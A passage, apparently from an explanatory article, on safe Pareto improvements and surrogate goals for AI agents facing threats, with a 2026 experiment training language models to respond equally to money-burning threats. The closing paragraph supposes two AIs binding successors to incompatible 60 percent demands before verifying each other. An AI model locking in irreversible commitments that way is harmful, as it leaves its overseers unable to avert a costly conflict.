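The proof assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and always finish running, and that players prefer to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff. It also assumes the players are certain that nobody will treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate. This last assumption is doubtful when one side makes threats. If a refusal left the threatener with 0 instead of −100, she would profit from threatening whenever more than one target in five gave in, rather than the 96 percent she needed before. A target who foresaw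 this might prefer not to renegotiate the explosion away, for much the same reason that Clippy declined to join Friendly's procedure.

### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are a kind of safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann named them in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

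In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as it does about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

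Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 and his agent refuses one threat in five. Without the surrogate goal, Alice carries out the threats his agent refuses, which costs Bob an average of $200 for each threat she makes. With the surrogate goal, the threats she carries out cost him nothing, and Alice is no worse off. Bob also doesn't have to judge how strong her position is, which he would have to do if he paid her to leave him alone. However, his agent still gives in to four threats out of five, and he loses the market each time.

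The arrangement works only if Alice believes that the agent cares equally about both threats. Even then, she has no particular reason to choose the harmless one. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertisements, but if Alice hadn't noticed the surrogate goal, this would change how his agent responds to her ordinary threats, perhaps for the worse.

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported tests of whether language models can follow such an instruction. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a money-burning threat that would cost the threatener the same, and measured how closely a model's responses to the two matched. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites the scenario with the corresponding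 ordinary threat, and responds to the new version without seeing the original. If it saw the original, it would know the threat was harmless and might be less inclined to give in.

The researchers also checked whether the models had started to care about burning money in general, since Bob wouldn't want his agent to neglect his business to rescue banknotes. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because a scenario without a threat to burn money goes to the model unchanged. These experiments test whether the agent follows the instruction, not whether a real threatener would believe that it does.

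Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify only afterwards. For some settings, they find efficient ways to determine whether an improvement exists, but they prove that the problem is NP-hard in others, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Agents may therefore miss an improvement that would have helped both.

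The two sides may also commit themselves before looking for a less damaging way to settle a conflict. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. If each takes a while to verify what the other has done, both may bind their successors before noticing that the demands are incompatible. A safe Pareto improvement could make the conflict less damaging without requiring the two to agree about fairness. But DiGiovanni, who wrote the agenda, warns that the AIs or the people overseeing them might already have made commitments that rule it out. The successors would then have to fight over the extra 20 percent, even if both could see a less damaging way to settle it.
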